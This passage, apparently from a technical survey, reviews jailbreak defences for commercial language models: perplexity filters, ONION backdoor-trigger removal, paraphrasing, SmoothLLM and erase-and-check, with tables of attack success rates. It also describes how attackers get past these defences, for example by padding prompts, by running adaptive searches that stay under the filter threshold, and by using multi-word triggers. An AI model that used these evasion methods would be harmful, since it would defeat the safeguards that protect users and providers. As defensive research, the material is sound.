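SPD and ConfGuard can run on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, and on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until January 2027. Of the three GPT models in the SPD tests, only GPT-4o mini is still available, according to OpenAI's published dates. To use SPD on a newer model, a deployer would have to collect jailbreaks that work on that model and retrain the classifier.

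Some models may support ConfGuard but not SPD, which needs several alternatives at each position. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the logprob of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but got a server error when requesting two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still returned the error. The empty logprobs reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* would rule out both defences for applications that require answers in a fixed data format.

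## Can a different model score the prompt instead?

A deployer who can't get prompt probabilities from the protected model can get them from another one. The deployer runs a small open model on their own machine and sends every user message there first. Only messages that pass the filter go on to the commercial API.

This design doesn't use the protected model's probabilities. One pass through the scoring model gives a logprob for every token of the prompt, including the improbable ones that OpenAI's API leaves out of its top 20. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses perplexity the same way to look for signs of manipulation in answers, and notes that the method works on models served through an API because it doesn't need their internals.

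The design works only if a suffix optimised on one model also has low probability under another. This is likely, because a GCG suffix is not ordinary language and most language models learn from broadly similar text.

### GPT-2 as the scoring model

Alon and Kamfonas tested this with GPT-2 in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one graphics processor and produced 1,407 attack prompts. Some still ended in the 20 exclamation marks that the search starts with, and the researchers did not count these as real attacks. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code.

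Nearly 90 per cent of the machine-made attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the real ones were above 200. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as a single word or phrase, and contained code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words.

A suffix attack is never that short, because it contains a complete request as well as a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier combines many small decision trees, so it can learn that high perplexity is suspicious only in prompts above a certain length.

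They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the filter flags):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The formula penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. A filter that catches every attack scores 83 per cent even if only about half the prompts it flags are attacks, while a filter that flags only attacks but misses half of them scores 56 per cent.

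| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

A threshold of 1,000 is about as good as any single threshold on this data, since the best value was 997. The classifier did better, catching 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

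The classifier's scores imply only a handful of false alarms among some 26,000 harmless test prompts, far fewer than Jain and colleagues found with self-perplexity. But the test was easier. The harmless prompts came from the same seven sources as the training data, and the suffixes all came from GCG with default settings, so the attack prompts probably had similar lengths. Kim and colleagues later defeated this design by padding the prompt with predictable text.

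Alon and Kamfonas did not test their filter with a model behind it. They counted a prompt as an attack if it was intended as one, whether or not it would have worked. They showed that GPT-2 can recognise suffixes made on Vicuna, but not how many successful attacks such a filter would prevent.

### The filter in front of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues put a whole-prompt perplexity filter in front of four models, including commercial ones, and used Llama-2-7B to compute perplexity for all of them. For each attack, they took the prompts they had collected for the undefended model and sent them to the same model behind the filter.

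The table shows attack success on 100 harmful requests, first without the filter and then with it. The last attack wraps the request in a long handwritten template and adds a suffix found by random search.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 3% | 3% → 1% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| PAIR | 69% → 69% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 17% | 34% → 30% |
| Handwritten template | 90% → 90% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
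| Template with random-search suffix | 89% → 88% | 90% → 73% | 93% → 61% | 78% → 70% |

The fall in PAIR's success rate from 71 to 17 per cent on GPT-3.5 is surprising, because PAIR's prompts are fluent and the filter did not reduce its success on Vicuna. PAIR writes new prompts for each model it attacks, so the GPT-3.5 prompts could have been less fluent than the Vicuna ones, but another defence in the same benchmark suggests a different explanation.

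Deleting every word that isn't in an English dictionary should barely change a fluent prompt. On Vicuna, this defence reduced PAIR's success only from 69 to 61 per cent. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success fell to 18 per cent, almost the same as with the perplexity filter. The two defences work very differently, so the similar results are probably not a coincidence.

Most of the prompts had probably stopped working by the time the researchers sent them again. PAIR tries many prompts and keeps one that succeeds, so some of its successes are lucky. The benchmark sets models to choose the most likely token every time, but a commercial model can still give a different answer on a second run. OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards in the meantime. Sending the prompts to GPT-3.5 again with no defence would show how much of the fall was due to the filter.

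The GCG result has a similar problem, because the filter may account for only a small part of the fall in attack success from 47 per cent to 0 on GPT-3.5. After Chao and colleagues published their attack prompts, GCG's success on the GPT models dropped to about 5 per cent without any filter, a drop they attribute to safety patches.

The filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 80 to 3 per cent. This is cleaner evidence, because Vicuna's weights are public and OpenAI can't patch it. However, Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the scoring model was closely related to the protected one. Luo and Han's later test is also encouraging, because a filter that used Llama-2-7B nearly stopped a suffix attack on GPT-3.5.

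None of the attacks in JailbreakBench was adaptive. Chao and colleagues point out that reusing prompts developed against an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against the defence.

### Comparing a separate model with self-perplexity

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of scoring. The filter used overlapping windows of 10 tokens and a threshold that flagged 0.5 per cent of 600 harmless prompts. Each protected model scored its own prompts in one version, while an open model, Llama-3-8B-RR, scored the prompts for all of them in the other. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

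| Protected model | Attack | No filter | Protected model scores | Llama-3-8B-RR scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 79.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | GCG | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | GCG | 79.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | Template with random-search suffix | 84.9% | 66.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-7B | Template with random-search suffix | 82.4% | 82.4% | 3.1% |
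| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | AutoDAN | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0% |

Self-perplexity stopped GCG on Mistral and Vicuna but had no effect on Gemma, so some models are evidently poor at separating adversarial suffixes from harmless text. A deployer who uses a separate scoring model can test several and keep the best, instead of being limited to the protected model.

The comparison somewhat favours the separate model, because Mura and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B-RR after finding that some models were better suited to detection than others. Its developers trained it to stop when it begins to produce harmful content, which may make its predictions erratic on some jailbreaks. That could explain how it caught AutoDAN's fluent prompts. A model of the same size without this training might not do as well.

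The thresholds also depend on very few prompts, since 0.5 per cent of 600 is three. Even so, the gaps are large enough to show that the protected model is not always the best model for scoring its own prompts.

### The N-gram study

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the scoring model's neural network with a table of counts. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and the study used pairs, or bigrams. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

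P(b | a) = count(a b) / count(a)

If "New" appears 1,000 times in a collection of text and "York" follows it 200 times, the probability of "York" after "New" is 0.2. The researchers added 1 to every count so that a pair missing from the collection would not have a probability of zero.

The filter uses a table of how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. It scores a prompt by looking up each pair in the table, which needs no graphics processor. It blocks the prompt if any window of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276. This threshold let through 99.9 per cent of natural text. Longer N-grams separated attacks from natural text less well, because most long runs of tokens are rare even in normal writing.

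This simple filter almost completely stopped two attacks that were not designed to evade it. Across ten open models, GCG's average success rate fell from 28 to about 1 per cent, and that of the template attack with a random-search suffix fell from 89 per cent to 0. The filter barely affected PAIR.

Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the filter. The random-search attack accepted a token swap only if the swap made a harmful answer more likely and kept the prompt below the threshold. It succeeded on 82 per cent of requests on average. This undermines the hopeful result of Jain and colleagues, whose adaptive attack in 2023 had difficulty meeting both goals. With a stricter threshold that rejected 5 per cent of natural text, the attack rarely succeeded on more than 25 per cent of requests on Llama-2-7B, but few services could tolerate rejecting that much normal traffic.

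Another test compared the bigram filter with self-perplexity, using 50 harmful requests and Llama-2-7B as the protected model. Each threshold let through 99.9 per cent of harmless text, and the attacker adapted to each windowed filter.

| Filter | Attack success | Median computation for the attack, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 1.5 |
| Windowed self-perplexity | 62% | 6.8 |

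The prompts that got past the windowed self-perplexity filter also passed one that measured self-perplexity over the whole prompt. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that they "cannot claim any advantages of self-perplexity" as a defence.

The table does show one possible advantage of self-perplexity, since the attack needed more than four times as much compute against it as against the bigram filter. Boreiko and colleagues consider this a false sense of security, because an attacker who spends the extra compute succeeds just as often. A deployer might still value the added burden, since some attackers have little compute. However, the researchers limited the search against self-perplexity to 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the standard attack, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

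This was a narrow test, with one protected model, one type of attack and a lenient threshold, and it did not include a separate neural model such as GPT-2. It still shows that a much cruder scoring model can match self-perplexity against a well-informed attacker, although neither filter did very well.

Boreiko and colleagues also sent adapted prompts made on Llama-2-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and many worked on those models too. An attacker can therefore use an open model to prepare a prompt that passes a bigram filter, then send that prompt to a closed model.

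### What a deployer gives up

A separate scoring model may split text into different tokens than the protected model does. A suffix that is 20 tokens long for Vicuna might be 25 or 30 for GPT-2, and a 10-token window would then cover less of it. This matters little for gibberish, which is hard to predict however it is split, but more for harmless text in languages that the scoring model's tokenizer handles badly.

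Boreiko and colleagues tested this by translating 300 requests into 12 languages. Their filter used Llama 2's tokenizer and counts from a collection that is officially all in English. It rejected 0.3 per cent of the requests in English, 26 per cent in Spanish, 38 per cent in French, 69 per cent in Finnish, and none in Chinese or Korean. The zeros may only reflect how the tokenizer splits Chinese and Korean scripts, as may also be true of the Bengali prompts that all passed a perplexity filter. The filter might also let through gibberish written in these scripts.

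Differences in training text cause similar problems. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it may assign high perplexity to the names of newer products and programming libraries. A commercial model is trained on far more code, languages and recent text, so its perplexities might raise fewer false alarms on normal traffic. This is probably the main advantage deployers lose without self-perplexity, and they can recover some of it by choosing a newer open model trained on the kind of text their users send.

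A deployer also has to set a new threshold for each scoring model. The best threshold in the GPT-2 study was about 1,000 for whole prompts. Boreiko and colleagues used 5,000 for windows scored by Llama-2-7B, 15,900 for whole prompts scored by the same model, and 38,276 for bigrams. Copying a threshold from one of these filters to another could block a large share of normal messages or miss most attacks, so the deployer needs to calibrate each filter on harmless messages from the actual service.

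If attackers know or guess which open model the deployer uses for scoring, they can also download it and test prompts until one passes. They couldn't do this with the self-perplexity of a closed model whose provider hides the probabilities. Keeping the choice secret offers some protection, but different models often assign low probability to the same text. In the N-gram study, even bigram scores correlated well with Llama-2-7B's on natural text.

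Finally, the deployer has to pay for the extra model and wait for its result, while a provider using self-perplexity could largely avoid both.

### Finding the suspicious tokens

A perplexity filter normally classifies a whole prompt or window at once, but the same probabilities can also show which tokens are suspicious. In 2023, Zhengmian Hu and colleagues proposed a method that does this with GPT-2 as the scoring model. The method labels each token as ordinary or adversarial based on the token's probability and its neighbours' labels.

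Neighbouring tokens help because adversarial tokens usually come in a run. A rare surname in a normal sentence is one improbable token among many probable ones, so the method can label it ordinary. Twenty improbable tokens in a row look much more like an adversarial suffix. A deployer could then delete the suspicious part, or highlight it for a moderator, instead of rejecting the whole message.

This could also help with long documents, where a small change has little effect on the average. *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered documents to mislead a search system. The change raised every document's perplexity, but never above that of the highest-scoring original, out of roughly 50,000. A threshold that let through all the originals would therefore have missed every altered document.

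More recent work uses changes in a model's uncertainty from token to token to detect attacks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests this idea on harmless prompts chosen to have perplexities similar to those of the attacks. This is a harder and fairer test than most, because a detector can't succeed just by flagging the prompts with the highest perplexity.

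### ONION

ONION uses a separate scoring model to find the trigger words that activate a backdoor. It calculates the perplexity of the full text, then deletes one word at a time and calculates it again. The suspicion score of word i is

f_i = p_0 − p_i

where p_0 is the perplexity of the full text and p_i is the perplexity without that word. A high score means that the text becomes much more natural when the word is gone.

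Suppose an attacker has planted the trigger "cf", and a user's message reads "I really cf enjoyed this film". If the message has a perplexity of 400 and deleting "cf" lowers it to 50, "cf" scores 350. Deleting "really" might lower it only to 390, for a score of 10. ONION removes "cf" and passes the rest of the message to the protected model.

The scoring model can be very small. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) runs ONION with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. But the model should suit the text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaces GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same design but was trained on source code. A separate model may work better than the backdoored model, which was trained on many examples of the trigger and might no longer give it a low probability.

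ONION scores a text of n words n + 1 times, so it takes far more compute than an ordinary perplexity filter on long prompts. Attackers can also evade it quite easily. *BadPre* (2021) found that ONION reliably removed a single trigger word but usually failed when the attacker put two side by side. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the text still looks unnatural and neither word stands out.

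Backdoors without odd words are even harder to stop. *BadApex* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite whole texts around a theme, which served as the trigger. The attack still succeeded up to 96.75 per cent of the time on average after two defences, including ONION with GPT-2 Large. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION on several backdoors in a news-classification task. ONION cut one backdoor's success rate to between 26 and 50 per cent, depending on the protected model, but two others still worked at least 98 per cent of the time. ONION is therefore weak against fluent text, as the perplexity filter is.

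### Ready-made filters

Deployers can use an existing perplexity filter instead of building one. The JailbreakBench software includes one for researchers, and NVIDIA offers another in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to applications. One of NVIDIA's tutorials puts a separate trained classifier in front of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to detect jailbreaks, and NVIDIA suggests its perplexity checks as an alternative.

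NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two such checks, both using GPT-2 Large. One calculates the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. In NVIDIA's test, this check caught 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flagged 0.04 per cent of other prompts. The catch rate is less impressive than it looks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks. The check could also miss a suffix in the middle of a prompt.

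The other check instead targets long, predictable prompts. It divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. This makes sense for handwritten jailbreaks, many of which are long role-play scripts in ordinary prose, but many harmless documents are also long and predictable. The check caught 31 per cent of jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flagged 7.4 per cent of harmless prompts.

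In the earlier example of a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, the length check would catch about 310 attacks and flag about 74,000 harmless prompts. If all the attacks were GCG suffixes, the other check would catch about 980 and flag only about 400 harmless prompts. NVIDIA intends its default thresholds only for English text and warns in its documentation of significantly more false alarms on other languages and code.

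NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the checks as a cheaper and faster alternative to asking a large model whether each prompt is safe. For prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the checks took an average of 115 to 157 milliseconds on a graphics processor but two to three seconds on an ordinary processor, which would be a noticeable delay in a chat application. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at once, so longer prompts take extra time.

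Running a second model also adds a point of failure. If NeMo Guardrails can't reach the server that computes perplexity, it logs the error and lets the prompt through. The application then runs without the filter, and users see no sign that anything is wrong. NVIDIA advises deployers to monitor the server and to combine the filter with checks that don't depend on an outside service.

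## Can changing the prompt replace scoring it?

A perplexity filter needs a scoring model to recognise a GCG suffix. However, the GCG search tunes the suffix as one exact string, so small changes often stop it from working. A deployer can therefore alter every prompt before it reaches the protected model, without knowing which prompts contain an attack. This requires only the prompt's text, so a deployer can do it with any commercial API.

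### Paraphrasing

The simplest way to alter a prompt is to have a language model reword it. Jain and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to paraphrase prompts with GCG suffixes, limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, and sent the results to three open models.

| Protected model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with paraphrasing | Success of the request with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
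| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which answered 95 per cent of the harmful requests even without a suffix. The small drop to 88 per cent occurred because the paraphrasing model, gpt-3.5-turbo, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca then received the refusal instead of the prompt.

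In this experiment, the commercial model reworded the prompts, and the protected models were open. A deployer could also put a paraphraser in front of a commercial model, because both take in and return only text.

Rewording prompts made answers to ordinary instructions worse, by about 10 per cent on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 per cent on Guanaco. Sometimes gpt-3.5-turbo, which did the rewording, answered an instruction instead, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit would cause more trouble in real use, since a paraphrase that short can't preserve a contract or a computer program. Rewording can also change answers in less obvious ways. Obadinma and Zhu found that it lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence even without an attack.

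A paraphraser doesn't always delete the suffix. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, examined 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna-13B had paraphrased. Vicuna removed the suffix from only 17. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request to write the answer as a software test or in Korean. The model can evidently interpret some suffixes, and paraphrasing them can produce a fluent jailbreak.

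Paraphrasing is also weaker against attacks that are already fluent, such as PAIR. In tests by Ji and colleagues on GPT-3.5-turbo, it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 92 to 56 per cent.

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can attack it too, by looking for a prompt that makes it output an adversarial string. Jain and colleagues gave only one example, in which their prompt made Llama-2-7B-chat, acting as the paraphraser, return all ten tokens of the string they wanted. They needed the paraphraser's weights, so the attack would be harder against a commercial model whose weights are hidden.

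Optimised strings can also still work when the text around them changes. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes a language model judge prefer a meaningless answer when comparing responses. The researchers searched for an attack string using reworded versions of the judge's instructions. The string they found had a win rate of 80.2 per cent under the original instructions, which the search had not used. This result applies to a defence that rewords only the instructions, and does not show that the string would still work if it were paraphrased along with the rest of the prompt.

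### Retokenization

Jain and colleagues also tried changing how the tokenizer splits the text without changing the text itself. A tokenizer builds common words by merging smaller pieces. If it randomly skips some merges, "studying" may become "study" and "ing". The model can still read the word, but an adversarial suffix that depends on particular tokens may fail.

Skipping 40 per cent of the tokenizer's merges reduced GCG's success rate from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 per cent on Guanaco, but raised it from 70 to 78 per cent on Falcon. Vicuna also became slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix, perhaps because its safety training had used normally split text. Ordinary answers got worse on both models on which quality was tested.

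Retokenization does not work through an API that accepts text and tokenizes it itself. The deployer can send "studying" but can't make the provider's tokenizer skip a merge. Adding a space or a punctuation mark inside the word would force a different split, but it would also change the text.

### How SmoothLLM works

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. It can replace characters at scattered positions, replace a continuous run of them, or insert new ones. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the deployer doesn't know where a suffix might be.

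SmoothLLM sends every copy of the prompt to the protected model. A judge, which can be a list of refusal phrases or another model, then decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote of these decisions and returns a randomly chosen answer that matches the result.

Suppose it makes five copies of an attack prompt, and each copy still jailbreaks the model with an independent probability of 0.2. The attack succeeds if at least three copies do:

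P = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote reduces the attacker's chance from 20 to about 5.8 per cent. But if each copy has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, the vote raises the attacker's chance to about 68 per cent, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. It therefore works well against suffixes that usually break, but poorly against fluent prompts that usually survive a few typing errors.

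The average success rate per copy can also mislead. If a fifth of attack prompts survive every change and the rest survive none, the average is again 20 per cent, but voting doesn't reduce the share of attacks that succeed.

### What SmoothLLM guarantees

Robey and colleagues prove a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops a suffix attack. They assume that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change, and succeeds otherwise. From k, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, and the number of changes, they calculate the probability α that one copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

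Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t)

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N.

The result depends heavily on k, the number of suffix characters that must change to break the attack. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix, so changing 5 per cent of a prompt means changing eight characters. If k is 2, about 99 per cent of copies break the attack. If k is 8, all eight changes must fall in the suffix, which happens in only about 1 per cent of copies, so the vote will almost always let the attack through.

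A deployer can't know k for a suffix that an attacker hasn't sent yet, and real suffixes may not have a sharp breaking point. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks without a suffix.

### The cost of the copies

SmoothLLM with ten copies makes ten calls to the protected model for every message. Robey and colleagues point out that this is far fewer than the roughly 256,000 queries GCG takes to produce one suffix. But an attacker makes those queries only to create an attack, while the deployer has to make the extra calls for every message, including harmless ones. A service that receives a million prompts would make nine million extra calls.

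Using more copies can increase the delay much less than the cost. On the researchers' hardware, going from two copies to ten increased the time per prompt on Vicuna from about 3.7 to 4.2 seconds. An API customer can also send the copies at the same time, but still pays for all of them and can't show the user an answer until the vote is over.

Fewer copies can still help. Replacing 10 per cent of characters at scattered positions in each of two copies of the prompt reduced GCG's success rate from 98 to 13.9 per cent on Vicuna and from 52 to 3.1 per cent on Llama 2.

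Randomly changing characters in the prompt also makes answers worse. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Using 20 copies of each prompt, with a continuous run of 5 per cent of the characters changed in each, lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent and Vicuna's from 77.4 to 71.9. With ten copies and scattered replacements, accuracy fell to 62.1 per cent for Llama 2 and 66.1 for Vicuna.

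Robey and colleagues describe a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote and then answers the original prompt. They report no loss of accuracy on InstructionFollow, which tests whether answers obey explicit requirements such as "use only lower-case letters". However, they can hardly have tested the rule as written, which answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. If the changes disable an attack suffix in the copies, the vote finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original prompt, which still contains the working attack.

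### SmoothLLM on commercial models

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. It kept the success rate of GCG suffixes from open models below 1 per cent on every model, although the researchers chose the best settings for each one after seeing the results. A comparison with a perplexity filter used fixed settings of ten copies of the prompt, with 5 per cent of the characters changed in each.

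| Attack | Protected model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

SmoothLLM matched the filter against GCG and beat it against PAIR, without using any probabilities. As in JailbreakBench, the filter did surprisingly well against PAIR on GPT-3.5. This time, deleting non-dictionary words had no effect, so prompts that had stopped working are a less likely explanation.

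Later tests of SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5-turbo were less favourable. Ji and colleagues, including Robey, found that it reduced PAIR's success rate from 92 per cent to only 60 to 62 per cent, depending on the type of change. In a 2026 comparison, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues found a fall from 56 to 34 per cent.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute gradients through random typing errors and a vote, so they optimised suffixes against a stand-in for SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead. These suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. But Reš and colleagues note that most of the stronger adaptive attacks developed later succeeded against SmoothLLM more than 95 per cent of the time.

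### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a set limit, and passes each shortened version to a safety filter that classifies text as harmful or safe. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt.

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker found the suffix. With a limit of 20 tokens, if the suffix is no longer than that, one of the shortened versions is the original request alone. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, it blocks the attack. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without a suffix, which was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with a small classifier trained for the task. Llama 2 correctly passed 97 per cent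 of safe prompts, and the classifier passed 98 per cent.

The number of checks grows quickly if the adversarial tokens can be somewhere other than the end of the prompt. A 20-token suffix requires 21 checks, including one of the full prompt. If the 20 tokens can form a block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the number rises to roughly 2,000. If they can be scattered through it, there are more than 10^20 combinations to check.

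The guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks that reword the request, but the defence often stops them too. Ji and colleagues found that it reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo from 92 to 12 per cent. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model, it succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without a defence.

The defence lowered accuracy on InstructionFollow from 60.8 to 48.1 per cent. One false alarm among many checks is enough to block a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues wrote their own safe prompts, which may have been easier to recognise as safe than InstructionFollow's detailed instructions.

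### Semantic smoothing

Like SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth (Ji and colleagues) alters several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the responses, but it rewrites the copies instead of adding typing errors. It uses seven kinds of rewriting, including correcting the spelling, changing verb tenses, summarising, paraphrasing and translating into French. The protected model can do the rewriting itself.

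Each rewriting method suits a different kind of prompt. Correcting spelling disrupts a GCG suffix but leaves a fluent jailbreak almost unchanged. A summary can remove the fictional story that makes a PAIR prompt work, but may also leave out details of a harmless request. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose a rewriting method for each prompt, using examples of GCG, PAIR and harmless instructions.

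On GPT-3.5-turbo, this version reduced PAIR's success rate from 92 to 28 per cent and AutoDAN's from 58 per cent to 0. Accuracy on InstructionFollow fell only from 60.8 to 58.7 per cent. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, it succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without a defence. The researchers did not run an adaptive AutoDAN attack on GPT-3.5-turbo because AutoDAN needs token probabilities that the API did not provide.

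### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Lin and colleagues combine SmoothLLM's random changes with SemanticSmooth's rewriting. Their defence damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or words, then repairs it with one of the seven kinds of rewriting so that the protected model receives normal text. The repaired copy usually differs from the original because the rewriting affects the whole prompt, not just the few damaged words.

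The model answers each repaired copy, and a judge counts acceptances and refusals. If more than half are acceptances, the model answers the original question. Otherwise, the user receives one of the refusals.

The tests covered three open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo. GCG's success fell from 95.2 per cent to 0 on Vicuna, from 49.4 per cent to 0 on Llama 2 and from 19.4 to 1 per cent on Qwen. On Qwen, the newest of these models, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success only to 12 per cent. Newer models may be better at reading text with errors, which would make SmoothLLM's changes less disruptive.

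Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo only against fluent attacks. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack develops and combines jailbreak strategies. In the adaptive test, PAIR revised its prompts against the defended model.

| Defence on GPT-3.5-turbo | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Accuracy on InstructionFollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 64% | – | 63.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 42% | 64% | 46% | 62.5% |
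| Erase-and-check | 8% | 40% | 10% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 34% | 56% | 40% | 44.0% |
| SemanticSmooth | 24% | 38% | 22% | 58.7% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 12% | 31% | 16% | 61.2% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify offers the best balance in the table, though nearly a third of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeeded against it. The figures for Disrupt-and-Rectify and SemanticSmooth come from versions in which a trained network chooses how to rewrite the prompt. When Disrupt-and-Rectify chose at random instead, PAIR succeeded 22 per cent of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 49 per cent, so the network accounted for much of the benefit.

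Accuracy also falls only slightly because, once the vote accepts a harmless prompt, the user gets an answer to the original wording. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth return an answer to an altered copy, which may have lost a requirement. They could also answer the original prompt after the vote, so the comparison doesn't show that repairing the copies preserves accuracy.

The defence requires more model calls and takes longer. If a language model does the rewriting, ten copies can take 21 calls: ten to rewrite the prompt, ten to answer the copies and one to answer the original. Lin and colleagues report 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with a baseline of 0.7 seconds. Two copies still reduced GCG's success rate from 49.4 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

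### What the 2026 guarantee proves

The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about voting. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy of an attack prompt, and let N be the number of copies. At least half of the copies get a refusal with probability 1 − ε or more if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

With ten copies, a 95 per cent guarantee requires the model to refuse each copy with a probability of at least 0.89. With two copies, the formula requires a probability above 1, so the two-copy version has no 95 per cent guarantee, however well it did in the tests.

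The bound is quite loose for small numbers of copies, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. With ten independent copies, a refusal probability of 0.7 already gives about 95 per cent under the exact formula, which is like the one for SmoothLLM.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that any attack will meet its condition. It applies equally to SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, and it doesn't cover a prompt whose altered copies usually still work. The researchers also calculate how much damage a prompt needs, but they assume that the refusal probability rises at least in proportion to the damage. A fluent jailbreak can violate that assumption if rewriting preserves the story or argument that makes it work.

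### AlcaTRAz

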